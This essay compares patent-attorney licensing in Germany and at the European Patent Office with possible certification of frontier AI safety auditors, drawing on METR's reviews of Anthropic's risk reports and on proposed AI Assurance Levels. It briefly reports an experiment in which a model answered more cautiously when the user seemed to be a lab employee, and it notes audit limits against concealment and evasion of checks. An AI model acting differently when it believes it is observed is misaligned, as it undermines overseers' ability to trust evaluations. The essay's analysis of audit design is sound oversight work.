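# Patent-attorney licensing as a model for certifying AI safety auditors

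## What patent attorneys and AI safety auditors do

A patent attorney has technical and legal training and is allowed to draft patents and represent clients before a patent office. In Germany and at the European Patent Office, candidates normally need to earn a degree in science or engineering, work for some years under a qualified attorney, and pass an exam on patent law. An AI safety auditor is an outside person or firm that checks a frontier developer's safety claims, systems and practices and reports a conclusion. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models.

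Patent attorneys have long had an organised profession, while AI safety auditors barely have one. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. Three months earlier, Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. So companies are hiring auditors before anyone has settled who is qualified to be one. Nobody seems to have proposed copying the patent profession to fill that gap, but the comparison is natural because both jobs require understanding a difficult technology and checking it against a written text.

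### One patent application

Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer discovers that a shallow spiral groove inside a rubber shaft seal stops the seal from overheating. She brings her patent attorney a drawing and some test results. The attorney must turn these into claims, the numbered sentences that define what competitors may not make or sell without permission. A claim to "a shaft seal with a groove" would be broad, but it would probably fail because other people have made grooved seals. If the attorney instead claimed only a spiral groove exactly 0.3 millimetres deep, the claim might succeed, but a competitor could avoid it by making the groove 0.4 millimetres deep. So the attorney asks why the groove works and which features the seal could do without, then writes a broad claim and narrower ones to fall back on if the broad one fails.

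Later, a patent examiner objects that the broad claim is not new, because an older Japanese application shows a seal with a spiral groove. The attorney reads the Japanese application and notices that its groove winds the other way and pushes oil out, while the client's groove draws oil in. The attorney narrows the claim to grooves that wind in the client's direction and argues that the older document would not have led a skilled engineer to reverse the groove. This reply can work only if the client's application disclosed the groove's direction when it was filed, because patent law forbids adding new technical content afterward.

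### One review of a frontier developer

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Some also publish risk reports arguing that particular models are safe enough. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent March and April checking that argument. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is detailed enough for readers to follow the check step by step.

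Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between levels of ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest extra tooling. METR obtained the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research pace, none of which were public.

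The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", meaning under 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with each of them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

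METR then graded the report's main claims on the information behind them, the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR agreed largely because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

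METR calls this a review, and it covered one section of one report. Anthropic also kept a general right to veto publication, which METR wants narrowed to a right to redact. The review still had the core of an audit, because outsiders read the developer's argument, examined the tests, records and staff answers behind it, and put their name to a conclusion. Patent attorneys do similar close reading, but they serve a client, while an auditor is supposed to serve people who cannot look inside the developer.

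### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use "audit" for at least three jobs, and someone good at one may be poor at the others.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring what it does. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without building harder tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee.

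Testing AI models is work for suspicious machine-learning engineers. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks constant and changed who the model seemed to be talking to. Its behaviour changed slightly on average, and it tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI lab employee. A tester has to know about such effects, and knowledge of the law would not help with that.

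Auditing compliance means comparing conduct with a written rule. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, a possible breach of state law. To check the accusation, an auditor needs the commitment, the statute and a list of what OpenAI has published, but not access to the model.

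Other rules are harder to separate from measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Claims about such thresholds also need careful reading. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. An auditor would have had to understand both the wording and the data to notice the difference.

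Judging adequacy means asking whether the safeguards would be enough even if the developer followed all its own rules. METR did this in the spring review when it objected that ruling out *full* automation of AI research is not enough, because progress could still speed up dangerously if AI systems ran all the experiments and did all the engineering while humans only chose the direction. The objection is to the test Anthropic set itself, and it applies however faithfully the company followed that test. A reviewer has to understand the hazard to make such an objection. METR said it did not look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning for other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as chemical and biological weapons or cybersecurity.

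A patent attorney's daily work is most like compliance auditing. The attorney argues that an invention meets the legal test for a patent and never has to certify that the test is a good one. An AI auditor who judges adequacy has to do something close to certifying that the test is good.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit proves also depends on what the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outside auditors, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

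| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, selected documents, key staff | Within a short test period, no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to system internals, logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
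| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No hidden training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections by independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers of the checks |

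The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more.

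They worry most about what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor's findings are correct for what was examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. For example, an audit team might test the public version of a model, find that its filters work, and never learn that staff use a version without them. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

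Two pieces of METR's work from autumn 2026 show why a label of this sort would be useful. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The other was a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, for which the company gave a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. The study looks closer to AAL-2 in its length and contact with staff, although it addressed one question and did not examine most of the company's practices.

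Deeper access had a drawback for everyone else. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could see the conclusion but had to trust METR's judgment in reaching it.

### Licences, certificates and registers

Credentials exist to support trust, but the terms for them are easy to confuse. Certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard of competence; uncertified people may still do the work unless the law says otherwise. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. Work that the law restricts to licensed or registered people is called a reserved activity. Registration is entry in an official list, which may or may not require proof of competence.

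Germany separates certification from licensing. According to *Patent Attorney Training*, a guide from the German patent office (DPMA), a candidate who passes the examination may use the title *Patentassessor*, which works as a certificate. To practise as a freelance *Patentanwalt*, she also needs a licence, in the form of admission by the Chamber of Patent Attorneys, which enters her in its electronic register. Representing others before the patent office for a living is reserved for patent attorneys and lawyers, but an inventor who lives in Germany may file her own application.

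Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation or a person is competent to assess others. For example, a national body may inspect a laboratory and confirm that it is fit to test electric cables. Brundage and colleagues would let any single evaluation organisation or small team carry out AAL-1 audits, but they expect accredited organisations to carry out audits from AAL-2 upwards and propose a programme to accredit them.

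A training company could certify anyone who finished its course as an AI safety auditor, but people without the certificate could still do the work. A state could open a register that auditors join by filling in a form. Neither would stop a developer from hiring an incompetent auditor. To prevent that, the law would have to allow only licensed auditors to perform audits, or to sign them.

### What "dual-track" means

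"Dual-track" here means competence in both technology and law. A patent attorney has both, which helps in a case like the shaft seal. An engineer working alone might see that the two grooves wind in opposite directions but not know that the application had to mention it from the start, while a lawyer who knew the rule might never think to ask about the grooves.

AI auditing may have to manage without people who have both the technical and the governance knowledge an audit needs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, observes that such people are rare and that the companies under audit often hire them away. In the same article, Miles Brundage proposes assembling "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and perhaps a university. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told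 Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. On either account, the team combines two or more kinds of expertise and no single member needs them all, so it is not obvious whom a licensing body should examine.

The patent profession's three entry requirements seem to address three separate problems, though this is an inference from the work attorneys do. The degree is meant to show that a candidate can understand an unfamiliar machine, which a few hours of questions on law cannot test. Beginners draft under supervision so that someone catches mistakes that would otherwise come to light years later, when nobody could fix them. The examination helps clients, such as engineers, who cannot tell a good attorney from a bad one themselves. The question is whether AI audits have the same three problems. They do have the third, since people who read METR's autumn assessment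 without most of the best evidence depend on the auditor at least as much as an engineer depends on her attorney. It is harder to say whether an examination could help them, because whoever marks it needs to know the right answers.

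## Germany: a science degree, 34 months of training and a state examination

To do the work of the attorney who handled the shaft seal, a mechanical engineer in Germany needs a university degree in science or engineering, a year of practical technical work, at least 34 months of training and a pass in a state examination. The Patent Attorney Act (*Patentanwaltsordnung*, or PAO) and a regulation on training and examination set these requirements. The patent office, DPMA, decides whether she may begin training, provides part of it and organises the examination. The Chamber of Patent Attorneys, the profession's self-governing body, then admits her to practice. If she takes each step without a break, she will sit the examination almost four years after finishing her degree.

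### Finding a training place

Her master's degree in mechanical engineering meets the academic requirement. For the year of practical work, DPMA accepts any manual or experimental work in a technical or scientific field, according to its leaflet for applicants, *Merkblatt zur Patentanwaltsausbildung und -prüfung* (2024). DPMA counts full-time hours, normally 40 a week, and she can combine several jobs of at least two months each. A job in industry normally counts, and so does laboratory work for an experimental doctorate. An internship that her degree course required does not count, because the practical work must be additional to the degree. Building model aircraft in a school physics club does not count either.

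A graduate then has to persuade a patent attorney, or a company's patent department, to train her. DPMA does not arrange places, and its *Admission to Patent Attorney Training* tells applicants to find one before they apply. Private employers therefore make the first real choice among candidates, and DPMA's figures do not include graduates whom every employer turns down.

### Which degrees count

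Mechanical engineering at a university is an easy case, but DPMA also has to decide about many degrees that are harder to place.

Eligibility for the regular route depends first on where the candidate studied. Germany's universities of applied sciences teach many of the same technical subjects as its universities, but only a university degree qualifies. A master's from a university of applied sciences does not, even if it entitles the holder to start a doctorate. A student may take a bachelor's degree at a university of applied sciences and then a master's at a university, but a bachelor's degree alone is never enough.

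The DPMA then checks the subject of the degree. It judges this by the applicant's modules and thesis titles, and treats the name of the faculty only as a hint. In a mixed degree, such as business and engineering, the scientific and technical parts must clearly outweigh the rest in both the bachelor's and the master's. A student who took mostly machine design and materials, rather than accounting and marketing, would probably qualify.

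DPMA regards mathematics in itself as neither a technical subject nor a natural science, but it judges each graduate's course separately because it accepts that mathematics courses increasingly deal with both. It treats medicine as a separate science that does not meet the degree requirement, though a doctor may be able to meet it with a related technical master's. Pharmacy counts as a natural science.

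Computer science, the most likely background for an AI auditor, is not among these special cases. The closest is business informatics, which the leaflet lists as a mixed degree that qualifies if the technical side clearly dominates. This suggests that informatics itself counts as technical, so an ordinary computer science degree probably qualifies. That inference is weaker for a computer scientist who took mainly logic, statistics and theory, because DPMA reads the modules and might see her as much like a mathematician. The practical year could also raise questions, because programming is not obviously "manual or experimental", although DPMA normally accepts paid work in a technical field.

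In its report for 2022, DPMA wrote that it had to decide on more and more borderline degrees, such as computational linguistics. It offers applicants an informal preliminary check, but only after they have finished the degree and the practical year and contacted a possible employer. Before then, students have to work out from the leaflet whether their course will count.

### Thirty-four months of training

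Our engineer spends the first 26 to 36 months in a patent law firm or a company's patent department. A company that trains her must promise to give her only work that serves her training. She also attends a regional study group, which the Chamber organises and experienced attorneys lead.

During this phase, she studies general law at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university. The course normally takes two years alongside the job and includes two short periods of attendance, several assignments, and a written and an oral examination at the end. Hagen runs the only course of this kind that the PAO recognises. A candidate with a suitable law degree can skip the course, and if she finished that degree before the training, she also saves four months of the first phase.

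Her trainer must certify that she has reached the goal of the first phase, or is about to, before she can start the *Amtsjahr*, or "office year", which lasts eight months. She spends one month in a patent division of DPMA and one in a trade mark division. At the Federal Patent Court, which hears appeals against DPMA's decisions, she spends two months with judges who deal with trade marks and four with judges who deal with technical cases. DPMA asks which classes of patent she has worked on so that it can place her well. A trainee who has argued that no skilled engineer would have reversed the groove can now watch judges decide whether to believe such arguments. This part of the training requires an office and a court with a steady supply of cases.

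The office year is unpaid, but trainees can apply for a means-tested loan at 3% interest and may work up to 15 hours a week in a side job. If that job is in intellectual property, DPMA has to approve it and can refuse if the job might damage trust in the impartiality of the office or the court.

If she does not reach the required standard, DPMA can extend her time at the office once, by up to two months, and her time at the court once, by up to six months. If she still falls short, her training ends and DPMA will not admit her to it again.

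### The examination and admission to practice

The examination has four written papers, two of four hours and two of three, usually on four consecutive days. Candidates take the oral examination in a group, with about 45 minutes for each person. They must pass both the written and oral parts. Those who fail can try again, but they get a third attempt only if their earlier results suggest that they will pass.

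The examination tests our engineer on law, not on pumps. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Patentanwalt Zulassung* (2024), an official guide to admission, lists the technical qualification as a separate condition, which the degree and the practical year satisfy. The examiners therefore need agreed answers only to legal questions, and they have statutes and decided cases to guide them. They rely on a university that examined her years earlier for her knowledge of engineering.

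After passing, she can work in a company's patent department as a *Patentassessorin*. For the freelance licence, she pays the Chamber €300 and shows that she has liability insurance of at least €250,000 per claim. The Chamber's grounds for refusal include serious financial trouble and other work that could endanger confidence in her independence. If no ground applies, the Chamber invites her to Munich to take an oath. Under the PAO (lexmea, *Patentanwaltsordnung*), she is now an "independent organ of the administration of justice". She can represent clients before the DPMA and the Federal Patent Court, and before the Federal Court of Justice when someone tries to have a patent declared invalid.

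### Ten years of practice instead of training

Many people do patent work in companies without being patent attorneys. The PAO lets them go straight to the examination after ten years of advising or representing an employer on intellectual property in Germany as their main occupation, including at least three of the last five years. Eight years are enough for someone who has passed the European qualifying examination (EQE), the European Patent Office's test. Similar work abroad can count for up to three of the required years.

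These candidates must describe their work in a signed report and swear that it is accurate, and their employer must confirm what they did and for how long. They skip the 26 months with an attorney and the placements at the office and the court.

A candidate with ten years of practice still needs a master's degree or the older *Diplom*, and DPMA judges its subject as strictly as it does on the regular route. She must also complete the law course at Hagen or an equivalent. However, her degree can come from a university of applied sciences, which the regular route does not allow. The PAO seems to be based on the assumption that people do not acquire a technical education on the job, since no amount of practice makes up for a degree in the wrong subject.

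In 2025, 28 of the 141 people who took the examination, about one in five, came through this route.

### Where the selection happens

Most people who take the examination pass. In 2025, DPMA admitted 164 people to training and examined 141, of whom 126 passed. The pass rate was higher in earlier years.

| Year | Admitted to training | Examined | Passed | Pass rate | Graded above "satisfactory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
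| 2021 | 131 | 174 | 166 | 95% | 31% |
| 2022 | 110 | 168 | 161 | 96% | 20% |
| 2024 | 110 | 138 | 129 | 93% | 15% |
| 2025 | 164 | 141 | 126 | 89% | 6% |

DPMA's admission figures vary slightly between reports. It first reported 131 admissions for 2021, then gave the number as 138 a year later. It reported 110 for 2024 but later described the 164 admissions in 2025 as a 38% rise, which implies about 119 for 2024. DPMA may revise its counts after the year ends.

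Nine in ten candidates pass the examination, which suggests that selection happens earlier. Little of it seems to happen during the training, since a rough comparison of the figures suggests that hardly anyone dropped out. DPMA admitted 110 people in 2022, most of whom would have reached the examination in 2025, and 113 candidates from the regular route took it that year.

The match may be partly coincidence, because the 113 can include people who were repeating the examination or had taken longer to train. The figures for the year before match less closely. DPMA admitted 131 or 138 people in 2021, and 138 candidates took the examination in 2024, but those candidates included people with ten years of practice. If there were about as many of those as in 2025, roughly 110 candidates came through the training, and up to a fifth of the 2021 group had left or not yet taken the examination.

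If most selection happens before the examination, it probably happens before the training too, through the degree rule, the practical year and the search for a firm. DPMA's yearly reports on training do not give the number of applicants it turned away or graduates who found no training place, so it is hard to know how strict this early selection is.

Good training may also explain the high pass rate. Candidates who spend almost three years learning patent law from attorneys, examiners and judges might pass even without careful selection. The figures don't separate the effects of selection and teaching. Either way, a new profession that copied only the examination should not expect nine in ten candidates to pass.

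Candidates with ten years of practice skip the organised training, so it would help to compare the two routes, but DPMA does not say which route the 15 people who failed in 2025 had taken. If all 15 came by the practice route, only 13 of its 28 candidates passed. If none did, all 28 passed and the regular route's pass rate was 87%.

Some candidates do fail the examination, and their share rose from under 5% in 2021 to almost 11% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with a grade above "satisfactory" fell from 31% to 6%. DPMA gives no reason. A new examination board took over in January 2025, which might explain part of the latest drop in grades, but grades were already falling.

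### Who examines and who disciplines

The examination board sits at DPMA, which took over appointing its members from the Federal Office of Justice in August 2022. The current board serves until the end of 2029. It has a chair, five deputy chairs, 20 judges and patent office members, and 86 patent attorneys or people with the *Patentassessor* title. Its chair, Ingrid Kopacek, is a presiding judge at the Federal Patent Court.

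Members of the profession therefore make up about three-quarters of the board, and they also decide whom to take on as trainees. They could use either role to keep out competitors. The pass rates suggest that they do not use the examination for this, but do not show whether firms offer fewer training places than they could.

The Chamber can revoke an attorney's admission, as DPMA explains. For breaches of professional duty, the PAO's table of contents in lexmea lists separate parts on the courts, the penalties and the procedure.

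The courts' role goes back to the government's bill for the present Act, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf einer Patentanwaltsordnung* (1964). Until then, the Chamber's board had judged disciplinary cases first. The bill moved these cases to a regional court, with appeals to a higher regional court and then to the Federal Court of Justice. Patent attorneys were to sit beside the judges, and public prosecutors were to take part. The Chamber's board kept a power to reprimand members.

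### Twenty-three years of patent law before the first examination

Before Germany had a national patent office, patent agents already made a living by helping clients obtain patents and profit from them, according to the history in the 1964 Deutscher Bundestag bill. No special law applied to these agents, and the Patent Act of 25 May 1877 did not change this. Anyone could advise inventors and appear before the new patent office without showing any knowledge of engineering or law.

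The index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the records of the German parliament, lists a committee's request that the Chancellor look into a special law for patent agents, but parliament left the matter unfinished.

From 1883, state authorities could ban an agent from the business if there was evidence that he was unreliable. The president of the patent office could only suggest a ban. Bans could remove dishonest agents but did little about honest ones who did not know enough. The work was also getting harder, because the number of applications kept rising and new laws of 1891 and 1894 added utility models (a simpler form of protection for inventions) and trade marks. By 1900, the government was reporting a worrying increase in cases where agents had harmed their clients through negligence or worse.

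An association of patent attorneys had tried to police the profession since the middle of the century. It came to believe that a voluntary body could not stop the abuses and pressed for a law.

The first Patent Attorney Act followed on 21 May 1900, about 23 years after the Patent Act. The act required anyone who wanted to be a *Patentanwalt* to prove his technical ability and pass an examination in law. By then, the patent office had been deciding cases for more than two decades, so those setting the examination had many past decisions to ask about.

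For 33 years after the Act, the German qualification worked more like a certificate than a licence. Existing agents and others could still advise and represent inventors without being admitted as patent attorneys, although the president of the patent office could bar them from appearing before it. The Act was meant to help the public find trained and reliable people, and the legislators wanted to see how the profession developed before giving it a monopoly or a chamber of its own.

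The second Patent Attorney Act, of 28 September 1933, came 56 years after the Patent Act. It created the Chamber and gave patent attorneys and lawyers a monopoly on patent work. Agents who had represented clients since at least 1 April 1931 could continue without taking the examination if they applied for a permit within three months, but they lost some of their work, including all foreign clients and disputes over whether a patent was valid. People who only gave advice or drafted documents had to notify the patent office.

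The Act had been in preparation for years, but it took effect under the Nazi government. A state that keeps a list of permitted practitioners can also remove people from it, and the 1964 bill had to provide for patent attorneys who had lost their place on the list for political, racial or religious reasons. It also had to provide for disciplinary rulings made on the same grounds.

The monopoly weakened after the war. In 1949, the economic council for the occupied western zones let new people obtain permits if they had technical training and three years of successful practice. Many employees of industrial patent departments had lost their jobs in the collapse, and the council wanted to let them work for themselves. It also took seriously the then-common view that the attorneys' privilege conflicted with the freedom to choose a trade.

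By November 1963, 665 people held permits, and 456 of them worked as employees in industry. Only 23 had received their permits under the 1933 rules, while 641 had used the exception introduced in 1949. The original grandfathering was nearly over, as its designers intended, but the later exception had no closing date.

The 1964 bill aimed to close this second route into the profession while letting permit holders keep working. Those with at least ten years of substantial practice had five years to apply for an easier examination. The examination would deal mainly with everyday tasks, and the examiners were to give most weight to how well the candidate had done the job. They could excuse people with especially long and extensive experience from the written papers and, by a unanimous vote, from the oral too. Industry employees with ten years' experience could apply on similar terms.

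The present PAO dates from 7 September 1966. The 1964 bill had proposed three years of training, including four months at the patent office and eight at the court. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Patentanwaltsordnung* (1998) set the minimum at today's 34 months. Candidates now spend only eight of those months at the office and the court. The practice route still requires ten years, as it did in the 1964 bill, but now leads to the ordinary examination.

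## The European Patent Office: one examination for patent attorneys from many countries

Admission by the Chamber lets the German engineer represent clients before the German patent office, but not before the European Patent Office (EPO). The EPO grants patents for about 40 countries under a treaty, the European Patent Convention, and keeps its own list of people who may represent clients before it. To join that list, she has to pass a second examination, the European qualifying examination (EQE).

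The other candidates come from dozens of countries, and the EPO controls their training much less closely than DPMA controls hers. The EQE therefore gives some idea of what an examination can achieve when the body that sets it cannot verify most of the candidates' preparation.

### The list of professional representatives

The EPO's *Chapter III* gives the text of Article 134 of the Convention, which allows only "professional representatives", the people on the EPO's list, to represent others. To join the list, a person must be a national of a member state, work in a member state and have passed the EQE. Representatives may then act in all proceedings under the Convention and open an office for that purpose in any member state.

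Some people can do this work without joining the list. A lawyer qualified in a member state may act at the EPO to the extent that her country lets her handle patent matters. An employee may represent her employer under Article 133 (EPO, *Part VII*).

The list exists alongside the national professions and covers only proceedings under the Convention, so a German attorney who wants to handle both German and European patents normally needs both qualifications. National bodies can give credit for the European examination. Germany, for example, shortens its practice route for people who have passed the EQE.

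Britain's regulator will excuse people who pass the EQE's new paper M3 from two British papers, according to *New EQE Paper M3 will provide exemption from UK Papers FD2 FD3*, a notice from the patent firm Marks & Clerk. The regulator compared the skills the papers test, such as drafting and judgment, and did not require identical formats. It decided this before anyone had sat M3, which candidates will first take in 2027.

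### A degree, or something equivalent, and three years of practice

The European Patent Organisation's *Decision of the Administrative Council of 14 December 2023* (2023), in force since January 2025, sets the current entry conditions. Candidates need a university-level qualification in science or technology, or must satisfy the examination secretariat that they have equivalent knowledge. Germany does not accept equivalent knowledge in place of a degree. The EPO's main page on the examination, *EQE*, gives biology, biochemistry, chemistry, electronics, pharmacology and physics as examples of suitable subjects.

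Candidates also need practical experience, which they can get in three ways. A trainee works full-time under someone on the EPO's list. An employee works full-time for a person or company in a member state, handles a wide range of European patent matters and represents the employer before the EPO. An examiner works full-time at the EPO, but must also spend at least a year as a trainee or employee before her exam passes count as a full qualification.

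A candidate needs one year of practice to sit paper F, two years for M1 and M2, and three for M3 and M4. Practice counts only after she has her technical qualification. She can add separate periods together, and the secretariat, staffed by EPO employees, can reduce the required time by up to a year. It also takes account of work on national patents.

The candidate has to prove all this to the secretariat. The EPO's *Implementing provisions to the Regulation on the European qualifying examination* (2019), which governed the older papers, required certificates from a professional representative, so the supervisor vouched for the trainee, much as a German trainer does.

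The EPO's three-year requirement is close to Germany's 34 months, but it is less strict about what that time must include. The regulation requires neither a university law course nor a court placement, and an employee who isn't supervised by a listed representative qualifies for the examination as quickly as a trainee. On the German practice route, she would need ten years. The EPO could hardly organise court placements in 40 countries, and it seems to compensate by examining candidates more thoroughly.

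The regulation sets no nationality requirement for the examination. In 2026, 28 Chinese and 22 Indian nationals sat at least one of the older main papers. If an Indian engineer in Munich passes every paper, the EQE certifies her competence, but she cannot join the list, which works as a licence, unless the EPO's president waives the nationality rule "in special circumstances".

### What the five papers test

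| Paper | Practice needed | Main task | Older paper that earns an exemption | First held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 year | Answer questions on patent procedure and analyse claims | Pre-examination | 2025 |
| M1 | 2 years | Assess an invention, earlier documents and a client's instructions | Pre-examination | 2026 |
| M2 | 2 years | Apply patent law to ordinary and exceptional situations | D | 2026 |
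| M3 | 3 years | Draft claims, defend an application, attack a patent | A, B and C, one part each | 2027 |
| M4 | 3 years | Write a legal opinion for a client | D | 2027 |

Paper F has a legal part and a claim analysis part. Suppose the pump manufacturer files an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a worldwide agreement, and later pursues it at the EPO. Both that treaty and the European Patent Convention then apply to the application. CEIPI's *Paper F 2026*, a model solution from a training centre for patent attorneys, reproduces a question in which candidates must mark as true or false the statement that the Convention prevails if the two treaties conflict.

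The answer is false, because the last sentence of Article 150(2) of the Convention gives priority to the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The next statement, that the European Patent Office and the European Patent Organisation are the same legal entity, is also false, because Article 4 sets up the Organisation and makes the Office one of its two organs. Candidates may consult any books and documents, so instead of remembering either article, they have to know that a written answer exists and find it in time.

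The claim analysis part is less like a legal quiz. In 2026, it concerned concrete reinforced with fibres instead of steel. *Our provisional answers to F 2026* (2026), written by tutors, notes the many definitions and the many versions of the invention, including one that did not work. A chemist who has never thought about concrete has to sort these out. The German state examination relies on the candidate's degree as evidence of technical ability, whereas the EQE tests some of that ability again, using an unfamiliar invention that the exam paper explains.

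M2 requires more writing, and at least half its marks must be for answers in the candidate's own words. The 2026 paper was worth 45 points. According to CEIPI's *Paper D1/M2* (2026), the first question was worth ten points and began with an international application in Japanese that relied on an identical Japanese application from exactly a year earlier. The applicant then took steps to bring the international application to the EPO. The candidate had to apply the rules to this history of filings and dates.

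M3 is the closest to the work on the shaft seal. In its first part, the candidate drafts claims, as the attorney did from the drawing and test results. In the second, she argues that an application meets the legal requirements and amends the claims if necessary, as the attorney did after the examiner found the older Japanese document. In the third, she takes the opposing side and argues that a patent or application should fail. *REE for New EQE adopted by Admin Council* (2023), from DeltaPatents, a firm that trains candidates, gives the planned length as 7.5 hours for M3 and up to 2.5 hours for M4.

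### Who marks the answers

Two members of an examination committee mark each paper separately, software marks it, or the two methods are combined under the regulation's implementing rules. Software can mark true-or-false answers quickly. In 2025, candidates received their paper F results three weeks after the examination, while those who sat papers A to D in March waited until 7 July, according to the EPO's *EQE 2025 results and next steps for EQE 2026* (2025).

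The committees and the Examination Board above them normally have equal numbers of EPO staff and members of the profession's own institute. The Examination Board can revise marks or order a committee to mark papers again. When an EPO employee chairs it, a member of the profession must chair the Supervisory Board, and vice versa. In Germany, members of the profession make up about three-quarters of the examination board, so they have more control over who may join the profession than they do at the EPO.

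Candidates can appeal only over a breach of the examination rules, not because they think an answer deserved more marks.

Even with a treaty to consult, specialists are not always sure what the examiners want. CEIPI warned that its M2 solution might not earn all 45 points. *Provisional answers to D1 and M2 2026* (2026) cannot explain why one question was worth eight marks and suggests that its answer may have missed something. It also describes the first question as rather difficult for people with only two years' experience. The examination secretariat later publishes an examiners' report and a possible solution for each paper, which future candidates can use for practice. The committee responsible for the paper writes both, and they carry weight because the Examination Board has the final say on the marks.

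### Replacing papers A to D

Until 2024, candidates took a pre-examination and then four main papers: A on drafting claims, B on replying to an examiner, C on opposing a patent and D on law. Paper F replaced the pre-examination in 2025. Papers M1 and M2 followed in 2026, the last year candidates could sit A to D. M3 and M4 complete the change in 2027. The EPO's *Strong EQE 2026 results highlight success of modernised examination framework* (2026) directs candidates to mock papers.

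The reform moves part of the testing into the training period. A trainee can now take paper F after a year, which leaves time to learn from a poor result. The reform also appears less lenient, because the old papers had a "compensable fail" grade for narrow misses, while the new regulation requires a pass in every paper.

Candidates who are partway through the examination can use their old passes for a limited time. Someone who has passed paper A need not draft claims again in M3, and someone who has passed D can skip M2 and M4. A compensable fail earns no exemption. According to the EPO's *Exemptions under Article 25 REE* (2026), a candidate who first uses an exemption in 2027 can use it for the last time in 2032, even if she misses several sessions.

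Candidates with three years' practice may instead skip F if they sit M1, M2, M3 and M4 in the same session. Under the EPO's *Rule 10(3) IPREE* (2025), a candidate who misses one of these papers fails that paper, whatever the reason, and can withdraw only from all four together. This probably stops people from enrolling for all four just to avoid F and then dropping the papers they are not ready for.

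### Who passes

The EPO's *Statistics on the results of the 2026 EQE* (2026) break down the results by candidates' country of residence and nationality, but not by whether candidates were sitting a paper for the first time or repeating it.

| 2026 paper | Candidates | All who passed | Living in Germany | Living in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 649 | 84% | 84% | 94% |
| M1 | 468 | 77% | 72% | 89% |
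| M2 | 474 | 65% | 62% | 86% |
| A | 678 | 54% | 53% | 57% |
| B | 710 | 76% | 74% | 89% |
| C | 919 | 56% | 52% | 78% |
| D | 879 | 57% | 50% | 78% |

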